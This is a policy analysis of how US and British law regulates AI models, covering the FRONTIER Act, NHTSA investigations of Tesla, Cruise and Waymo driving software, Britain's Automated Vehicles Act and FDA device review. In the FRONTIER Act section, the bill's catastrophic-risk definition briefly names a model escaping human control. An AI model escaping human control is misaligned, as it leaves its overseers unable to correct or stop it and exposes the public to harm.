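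The bill also works only if older laws already cover the right harms. A feed of harmless videos that keeps a child awake probably breaks no federal law, so no agency could use the bill to regulate it. The rules would apply to how people use an algorithm, so they would be poorly suited to a general-purpose model that could be dangerous before anyone releases it.

### General-purpose models in 2026

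For most of the time since 2024, the federal government has examined frontier models mainly through voluntary testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a small institute inside the Commerce Department access to new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Like Britain's AISI, it can test a model and advise the developer but can't stop a release. Private testing has also expanded. According to Lorica, Anthropic now gives researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's.

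In June 2026, the US government wanted to stop the release of an AI model but had no law designed for that purpose. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the Commerce Department cited national-security risks and used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

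The episode shows that an existing agency can act quickly against a frontier developer. But export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology out of the wrong foreign hands, and they are an odd tool for deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell. They don't specify which tests a model should pass or what a developer must fix before selling it again. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

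The government therefore had very few options between a voluntary test and an emergency ban. Sector regulators usually have more. A vehicle regulator can ask for data, open an investigation, negotiate a fix or order a recall, and a carmaker knows roughly what leads to each. No agency had a comparable set of powers over general-purpose models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23, 2026, would create some of those powers. It covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in work on a model after its main training run. Its generality test comes from California's SB 53.

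The ad recommender would therefore be exempt, as it is in California, and a driving model that a company adapted from a large general-purpose one probably would be too. The bill doesn't assign either model to a sector agency, so both would stay with whichever agencies already have power over them, if any do.

The bill places more duties on larger developers. The revenue and spending figures below are totals for the previous 36 months, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

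| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a covered model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; pay for an independent audit every year; register with the Commerce Department |
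| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its safety measures are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

The bill's duties apply only to companies that build a covered model, which avoids the main problem with using spending alone. The hypothetical carmaker that spends $558 million a year on AI would spend about $1.67 billion over 36 months, enough for the second tier, but it would have no duties under the bill because it builds only a driving model.

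The spending figures, however, include all AI development. Suppose a company with high revenue spends $2 billion on a covered chatbot and $8 billion on ad recommenders over three years. Its ad models would put it in the top tier, but only the chatbot would have to meet that tier's requirements. That seems reasonable if the tiers are meant to measure what a company can afford, but the ad spending shouldn't count if they are meant to measure danger.

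The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also suits general-purpose models. It requires that a model contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. A flaw in a driving model that killed one person in each of 60 separate crashes would probably not qualify. A vehicle regulator would treat that flaw as an urgent defect, which is a good reason to leave driving models with that regulator.

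#### Who would do the work

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license the outside bodies. The position would sit within an existing department rather than a new agency, but an official whose only job is to regulate frontier AI comes close to the new rulemaking body that the White House told Congress not to create.

The licensed bodies would do much of the technical work and could subcontract parts of it to specialists. This would help with the hiring problem because private firms can pay more than the government. But the Under Secretary would still need enough experts to judge whether a body's test methods were sound, and would have only 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules.

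The developer would also hire the body that assesses it. Lorica points out the weakness of a similar arrangement in finance, where banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage securities got top ratings before the financial crisis. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest, and a body could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the body would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, so the threat of losing its license would have to be its main incentive to assess models carefully.

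#### Emergency orders

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court, and violations could cost up to $10 million a day. This power is much closer to ordinary regulation than the June export controls were, because the bill specifies what the government must find, what it must put in writing and when the order ends.

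These orders could affect some specialized models because, unless an order said otherwise, it would also apply to any later model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. For example, an order suspending a chatbot would cover a robot-control model that the developer trained largely on the chatbot's outputs, however little compute the robot model used. The order would not bind an unrelated robotics company unless that company knew about it and worked with the developer.

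The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A sector agency could still act on other grounds. For example, the road-safety agency could recall a car for an ordinary defect if the frontier model in it kept missing red lights. It is less clear whether the president could repeat the June action, since the government might describe its reason as national security instead of catastrophic risk.

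#### Effects outside the frontier

As introduced, one part of the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. This part may affect specialized models more than the bill's sponsors intended. Its definition of a developer covers anyone who builds or trains an AI model, and its reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no compute threshold or generality test.

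A company that trains its own driving model could therefore argue that a state can't make it report the model's failures. The argument might fail, because the clause's heading refers to frontier AI and states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. If it succeeded, the company would have no reporting duty under the FRONTIER Act and no new one under state law, and only the federal road-safety agency could ask for the information. Limiting the clause to frontier models would solve the problem.

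The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but never lower it. Raising it makes sense as a way to exempt models that have become ordinary as the frontier advances. But the Under Secretary couldn't lower it if better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, or add a lower threshold for biology models, as President Biden's executive order did. A threshold that can only rise is consistent with the aim described by one sponsor, Scott Franklin, who says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill is for the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

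#### Status in December 2026

The bill has not become law. In September it was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with six sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Politico reported that Lori Trahan, the leading Democratic sponsor, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

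Trahan released a summary of her changes on November 19. The new version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does, which would probably remove most of the danger to state rules on driving models. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text was still not public by late November.

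The existing bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). But Democrats will have only 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill, and President Trump could veto it. A version that no Republican supports is unlikely to become law soon.

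### Proposals for a new federal agency

Some proposals would give the work to a different existing department. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers above a compute threshold submit their models for testing before release. The Department of Energy would house the testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and weapons scientists, so it could test for nuclear or biological dangers better than a trade department. But it has no obvious expertise in recommenders, and a threshold based on compute alone would send it the ad recommender as well.

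Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the supervision of a government agency, and that an AI version would have no comparable law to enforce and no agency supervising it. They want Congress to create a new expert agency, with rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and personal data.

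Ramzanali and Lenhart base their argument on an analogy with software. Programmers who take shortcuts to meet a deadline build up "technical debt", which makes each later change harder. Congress, they argue, has built up "regulatory debt" by relying on laws written for other purposes and industries. The Privacy Act of 1974, for example, applied only to federal agencies. Later privacy laws each dealt with one sector or scandal, such as the 1988 law on video rental records, which followed a reporter's discovery of what a Supreme Court nominee had been watching. Ramzanali and Lenhart say a frontier law for a few companies may be necessary, but would add to the debt if nobody repaired the existing laws.

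This argument is strong for ad recommenders, whose most common harms come from how companies collect personal data and compete for attention. The FRONTIER Act addresses neither practice. The agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would cover both, regardless of how much compute a recommender used. The argument is much weaker for driving and medical models, because Congress long ago wrote laws for those products and gave agencies the power to enforce them.

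The argument for a new agency is partly an argument for better laws, which would help whoever enforced them. Without a national privacy law, a new agency would have the same trouble regulating an ad recommender that the FTC has now. If Congress passed such a law, it could give the FTC the staff and powers to enforce it, which would probably be quicker than setting up a new agency. A new agency makes more sense for testing general-purpose models, because no existing regulator has that job and few have the people to do it.

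## Driving models under American recalls and British authorization

Road-safety agencies have an advantage in dealing with driving models because driving errors happen in public. The United States and Britain have given those agencies different jobs. An American company can put a driving model on the road without federal approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, steps in if the model proves dangerous. Under a British law passed in 2024, a car can't legally drive itself until the government has authorized it. Most of the British system has not started yet, whereas the American one has a long record.

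### NHTSA's powers

Federal safety standards cover parts such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but they don't include a driving test. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards. On September 3, 2026, for example, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla told the agency that it had certified the cars. After service began that day, NHTSA opened an audit to find out how Tesla had certified them and whether it had decided that some of the standards didn't apply.

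Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Mondaq reports that NHTSA kept this requirement when it amended the order in April 2025.

The agency's Office of Defects Investigation uses these reports, along with complaints and news stories, to look for defects. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, which it aims to finish in 120 days, and can upgrade that to an engineering analysis, which it aims to finish in a year. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and repair it, replace it or offer a refund. For a driving model, a recall usually means sending the cars new software.

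Most recalls happen without a formal investigation. The Transportation Department inspector general's audit *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) counted 966 recalls in 2019 but only 88 new investigations. Often no investigation was opened because the manufacturer had already agreed to a recall.

### Toyota's electronic throttles

In 2009 and 2010, many Toyota owners reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. Some suspected the electronic throttle, which uses software instead of a cable to connect the accelerator pedal to the engine. Congress wanted an independent answer, but NHTSA didn't have enough software and electronics specialists to give one, so it borrowed engineers from NASA.

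Over ten months, the NASA team checked more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code for flaws and tested whether electromagnetic interference could open the throttle. In February 2011, the government announced that the team had found no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous high-speed incidents. NHTSA blamed floor mats that trapped the pedal and pedals that stuck. But NASA cautioned that nobody could realistically prove that such a complicated system would never fail. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified that flaws in the throttle code could have caused it.

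In this case, NHTSA did need to understand the software. From outside, a car with a trapped pedal behaves just like a car whose software has opened the throttle, so NHTSA couldn't tell the two apart from crash records alone. People had written Toyota's code, so others could read it and look for mistakes. That method would be much less useful for a driving model, because reading its parameters one by one wouldn't explain why it failed to see a cyclist. An investigator would learn more by showing the model thousands of cyclists in different light and weather.

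Ryan Calo, a law professor, cited the Toyota episode in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution. NHTSA had needed NASA's help to judge a car's software, and Calo expected other agencies to face similar problems with drones, surgical robots and driverless cars. He proposed a federal body of engineers and other specialists that would advise these agencies but would not, at least at first, write rules for robots.

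The Toyota case supports Calo's point about skill, but it also shows that an agency can borrow skill without giving up any of its powers, since NHTSA kept control of the investigation and the recalls. A permanent commission would be more useful for learned models than for throttles, because few agencies employ people who know how to test such models and NASA isn't an obvious place to find those people. The commission would still depend on the road agency to ask for help early enough and act on its advice.

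Regulators' lack of skill was only part of the problem with Toyota. The company deliberately concealed information about defects from NHTSA, and it forfeited $1.2 billion in a criminal case that involved investigators from the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. A robotics commission could have examined everything Toyota handed over and still missed the information it withheld.

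The inspector general has repeatedly criticized NHTSA's staffing. In 2011, an audit prompted partly by the Toyota recalls made ten recommendations, some meant to ensure that the defects office had the workforce and expertise it needed, according to Behm (2016), an official in the inspector general's office. Four years later, after General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, another audit found weaknesses in data analysis, staff numbers and training, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

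### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise employees met officials from NHTSA and from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permit. Some of the employees knew about the dragging but didn't mention it and left officials to see it for themselves in a video. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all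 of it clearly.

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order.

The penalties came much later, in 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties total about $2.1 million, less than 0.2% of what Toyota forfeited. Toyota's penalty should have been larger because its concealment affected far more cars, but $2.1 million is a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. Losing the permit did Cruise far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service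 across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Regulators needed almost no machine-learning knowledge to see from the last few seconds of a video that the Cruise car had behaved dangerously. They needed somewhat more to judge the remedy, because someone had to establish that the software had misjudged the type of collision before anyone could tell whether a change would prevent a repeat. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to make that change.

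The California DMV could take Cruise's cars off the state's roads quickly because they needed its permit to drive there. NHTSA had no permit to withdraw because it had never given Cruise permission to drive.

### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

The supervised driving software that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that was supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

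NHTSA has been examining that warning system since October 17, 2024. Its first investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that investigation, describes cars that failed to recognize glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before impact. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

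The fatal crash took place in November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report the following June and began developing an update to the warning system a day later. By the company's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also announced a new way of processing camera data that it said dealt with glare. When NHTSA closed the first stage on March 18, 2026, it still didn't know when the update had gone out or which cars had it. It also suspected that Tesla had underreported crashes because of limits in how the company labeled its data.

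NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis that day. The investigation now covers 3,203,754 cars, and this stage is often the last before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

The agency's questions have become much more technical. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on July 2, investigators asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. They also asked how long the system takes to detect that its view has worsened, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognize at all. They requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

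NHTSA also asked about Tesla's use of "regressions" as a measure of performance. In software, a regression is something that works worse after a change than it did before. The agency asked Tesla to define the term, explain whether the definition had changed, and provide comparisons between versions. An investigator who understands those comparisons can find out whether Tesla knew that an update had made its cars worse at seeing through fog.

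NHTSA also asked how many miles Tesla's cars had driven each month in each driving mode. Mileage is needed to judge whether nine crashes are a lot. Nine crashes might be a good record if cars using FSD had driven a billion miles in poor visibility, but would be a very poor one if they had driven a million.

This case therefore falls between the Toyota and Cruise cases. Investigators have to know what the model's cameras can see and how each version differs from the last, but they don't have to explain how the model turns an image into a steering command. Tesla holds nearly all the information they need, so NHTSA's power to demand documents matters as much as the agency's engineers.

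A second Tesla investigation depends more on behavior alone. NHTSA opened *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) on October 7, 2025, and it covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The alleged violations include driving through red lights. According to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), complaints had risen from 58 to 62 by December, and NHTSA gave Tesla until February 23, 2026, to answer its questions. Tesla argues that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to take over, but many of the drivers involved said they got no warning before the car did something unexpected, which would weaken that defense if true.

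The public can check very little of this. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November on three more American crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was reportedly on. That doesn't show that the software caused them, and outsiders have trouble investigating because the public versions of the federal records are redacted.

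### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, but some Waymo cars failed to do so in 2025. On October 17, after media reports of one case, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2,000 vehicles (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA later wrote to Waymo that the car in that case had come out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it.

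Waymo already knew about a similar case. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's monitoring found on September 22 that a car had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then driven on before the stop arm retracted.

Waymo's explanation, according to recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, was that it had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. While waiting for a school bus, a car could determine that it was in the way and drive on to clear the path. A road-safety official can recognize this fault without expertise in machine learning.

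According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17 and told NHTSA on December 10 that it was recalling the software in 3,067 vehicles. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order a recall.

The update didn't end the violations. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had documented 23 of them by late January, including some after the recall. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were traveling to and from school.

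One of the later incidents had a different cause, an error by a remote assistant. On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) says the NTSB found that five other vehicles had also passed the stopped bus. Studying the driving model alone would not have revealed this failure, because the wrong answer to the car's appropriate query came from a person. It would still be useful to know why the model needed help with a bus that had flashing lights and two extended stop arms.

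On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix in every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, NHTSA began checking the remedy about eight months after Waymo's last citation. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) says the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, which may lead it to examine more closely how Waymo tests its updates.

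Much of the evidence in Austin came from cameras on the buses. A regulator can judge a car by its behavior alone only if someone observes that behavior, and few other parts of a car's journey are filmed by anyone outside the company.

#### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) says that Waymo told the agency about the collision that day and filed the required crash report five days later. Waymo's reporting compares well with Cruise's.

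Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that its model predicted a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the model is right, the car did much better than an attentive human driver would have.

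But the comparison starts with both drivers going 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared, because there were double-parked cars, other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is asking how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off time, including whether they obey speed limits. A road agency is well placed to answer that question because it is about driving.

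Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026. The first, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. The second, described in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), covered up to 3,871 vehicles. Both recalls describe bad driving in terms that would apply equally well to a person.

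### The speed of investigations

NHTSA has several of these cases to handle at once. The table leaves out the Santa Monica investigation and Tesla's two older recalls.

| Subject | Opened or announced | Vehicles | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | October 17, 2024 | 2,410,002, later 3,203,754 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Tesla FSD and traffic violations | October 7, 2025 | 2,882,566 | Preliminary evaluation; answers due February 2026 |
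| Tesla Cybercab certification | September 3, 2026 | About 1,000 | Audit |
| Tesla robotaxis in school zones | October 9, 2026 | About 1,000 | NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate |
| Waymo school-bus remedy | November 9, 2026 | 2,895 | Recall query |

The school-zone case began with a petition from a member of the public. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the petition, which accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding and is supported by three videos.

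NHTSA is slow to investigate defects. The Transportation Department's inspector general examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, against a target of 365. Eleven of the 27 were still open at the time of the audit, so the final averages must have been longer. In a smaller sample from 2021, preliminary evaluations had been open for a shorter average of 296 days, but half of the cases were also unfinished.

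The preliminary evaluation in Tesla's poor-visibility case lasted 517 days, more than four times the target. In the older sample, checks on whether a recall had worked stayed open for an average of 488 days. If the new Waymo case takes that long, NHTSA will finish it in March 2028, and Waymo will probably have replaced the software many times by then.

More staff might not fix this. Between 2016 and 2021, the main investigative and supporting divisions of the defects office grew from 54 employees to 88, but the office still opened about 18 preliminary evaluations and four or five engineering analyses a year. Employees blamed limited resources and a large volume of letters, but also management approvals and the time manufacturers took to answer questions. The auditors also found weak supervision and missing documents. An agency with these problems could hire excellent machine-learning engineers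 and still take two years to reach a decision.

NHTSA also lost some of its engineers in February 2025, when Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency cut staff at the agency, which was investigating Musk's car company, Tesla. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* put the total at 70 to 80 people, or about 10% of the agency, through both firings and buyouts. The small team responsible for the safety of self-driving cars lost about half its members.

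The Verge's *NHTSA staffers evaluating the risks of self-driving cars were reportedly fired* puts the firings alone at about 30 and cites a dismissed worker who thought they could weaken the agency's understanding of the technology. NHTSA called the cuts "modest", according to Fortune (2025). That word might describe the loss of a tenth of an agency, but not the loss of half of the people who understand a new kind of product, especially when the agency is about to ask Tesla how its software performs in fog.

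### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government makes the main decision before a car goes into use. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains the steps. A vehicle first needs type approval, which checks that it meets technical standards. The transport secretary then decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally, and authorizes it if so. After that, the government can monitor safety data and enforce the rules, and independent investigators can examine the causes of incidents.

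The Act applies this test only to cars that nobody has to monitor as they drive. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* quotes the definition of autonomous travel, under which no individual controls the vehicle or monitors it "with a view to immediate driving intervention". Tesla's supervised software wouldn't count, because its driver must monitor the car and be ready to intervene immediately. The Act's authorization process would therefore not have addressed the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, although ordinary vehicle approval rules would still apply.

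#### Who answers for the driving

Every authorized vehicle must have an authorized self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. This could be the carmaker or the developer of the driving model. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* explains that this responsibility continues after authorization. A person in the car may have to take over when asked, but isn't responsible for the driving while the system is on. If nobody in the car is expected to take over, a licensed operator also has duties.

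People will still argue over who is responsible. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a hypothetical truck that leaves its depot with dirt over a sensor and then fails to detect another vehicle. The developer might blame the operator for not cleaning the sensor, and the operator might ask why the automated system let the truck drive.

The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to give false safety information or withhold information it should have provided. The offence is more serious if someone then dies or suffers a serious injury. Britain therefore has a law written for something like the Cruise case, in which American prosecutors used a general law on false records. The British investigators will look for causes without assigning blame, which may make engineers more willing to explain a mistake.

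#### Careful and competent drivers

Authorized vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The technology trade group techUK accepts in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that this is well above the standard of an average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

The British government has drafted ten principles to explain what the standard means. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists them in full. Under these principles, a car should predict hazards, adjust to the weather, recognize its own limits and take particular care around people such as children and cyclists. Any data used to compare it with human drivers should represent British conditions. This requirement matters for American companies because a model that drives very well in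 Phoenix could still struggle on a narrow London street.

These principles describe behavior, and the government decided against a separate principle on explainability. A company wouldn't have to show why its model chose to brake, provided the car braked when a careful driver would have. The American cases mostly support that decision, because officials could recognize what the Cruise and Waymo cars had done wrong without an explanation of the model. A principle requiring an explanation might have rewarded companies for giving one that sounded plausible, whether or not it was true.

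Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at Stewarts, point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the draft principles don't expressly cover cybersecurity, data collection or monitoring, and concentrate on the period before deployment. Other parts of the Act deal with monitoring, so these omissions may not matter much once all the rules exist, but they would be serious if ministers authorized cars before settling the details of data-sharing.

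#### What has started

| Part of the framework | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permits for driverless passenger services | Ministers laid regulations before Parliament on April 23 |
| Limits on marketing terms | Ministers laid regulations before Parliament on July 7 |
| Safety principles | Consultation closed on September 9; Parliament must approve the final version |
| Remaining rules, including data access | Consultation expected around the turn of the year |
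| Full framework | Planned for 2027 |

In Britain, permits come first. In the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), the government said the scheme would begin that spring and promised independent safety assessments. Waymo, Wayve and the Chinese company Baidu had planned London trials for 2026.

The marketing rules reserve words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" for authorized or listed vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of two years in prison. On a plain reading, a company could not sell a supervised system in Britain under the name Full Self-Driving. The rule requires no technical expertise, and it addresses a cause of crashes: drivers who believe the car can drive itself.

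Everything else is largely untested. No car has been through the full authorization process, because Parliament hasn't approved the principles ministers must use to judge cars. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to vehicle data among the most important open questions. Nobody knows yet whether the government will have enough skilled staff to challenge a company's evidence, or how it will react when an authorized car first kills someone.

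### A replacement model

Suppose a company replaces its entire driving model overnight with one trained on different data, while the cameras, the brakes and the name on the screen stay the same.

In the United States, the company generally wouldn't need NHTSA's approval, and the agency might learn little more than that there had been an update. It would find out more if cars running the new model crashed often enough to show a pattern, or if the company had to file a recall. Even then, its information could be incomplete. After investigating Tesla for 17 months, NHTSA still couldn't match an important update to the cars that had received it.

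Crash records also accumulate too slowly to test a single version. Suppose human drivers kill five people for every billion miles they drive, which is close to the British average. If a fleet drives *n* miles without killing anyone, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible death rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the new model is at least as safe as people, the fleet would need to drive this far without a death:

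3 ÷ (5 ÷ 10^9) = 600 million miles

Regulators cannot wait for the death rate before deciding whether a version of driving software is safe. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would take more than three and a half years to drive enough miles to measure it. Waymo's school-bus recall covered software released over 11 weeks, in which the same fleet would drive about 35 million miles. Minor collisions and traffic violations are much more common than deaths, so they would give an earlier warning.

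Britain's system should do better, because the authorized company must keep its vehicles within the rules after an update. The transport secretary must also assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year, but a yearly average could hide a recent decline. If a company replaced a good model with a worse one in October, nine months of good driving would raise the average above the cars' current performance.

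Much depends on whether a company needs a new authorization when it replaces the model, and the detailed rules are unfinished. If every small update needed approval, companies would be slow to fix dangerous faults. If companies decided for themselves which changes were significant, British authorization would have the same weakness as Ofcom's risk assessments, which platforms write about their own products. A sensible rule would let companies release urgent fixes immediately but require a new assessment when they replace the model or greatly expand where it can drive.

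NHTSA could get some of the same benefit without requiring prior approval. Its standing order already requires companies to report crashes, and it could ask them to report major model changes too. Each report would give the version number, the vehicles receiving the new model, and the results of the old and new models on the same tests. NHTSA might need clearer authority from Congress to demand this from every company in advance. It would also need staff who could tell when a company had chosen easy tests, and it let many such people go in 2025. It wouldn't have to examine the model's parameters.

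## Medical devices and home robots under product-safety agencies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with replacement models longer than NHTSA has. It authorized its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995, and most companies now need its permission before selling one. Hospital software can change as suddenly as a car's driving model, so FDA has had to decide which changes need a new review.

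By contrast, no federal agency tests home robots before they go on sale, and companies have started selling humanoid ones to American households. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) would deal with a robot that hurt someone at home, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) would deal with one that hurt someone at work. Both agencies know a great deal about dangerous machines but have little experience with machines that learn.

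### How AI devices reach the market

FDA's authority depends on what a company intends its software to do. Software meant to diagnose or treat a disease is usually a medical device. Congress has excluded some kinds, including wellness apps and certain tools that advise doctors and let them check the basis for the advice. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that FDA sorts devices into three risk classes and that most AI devices have fallen into the middle one.

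Makers of these devices normally use a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

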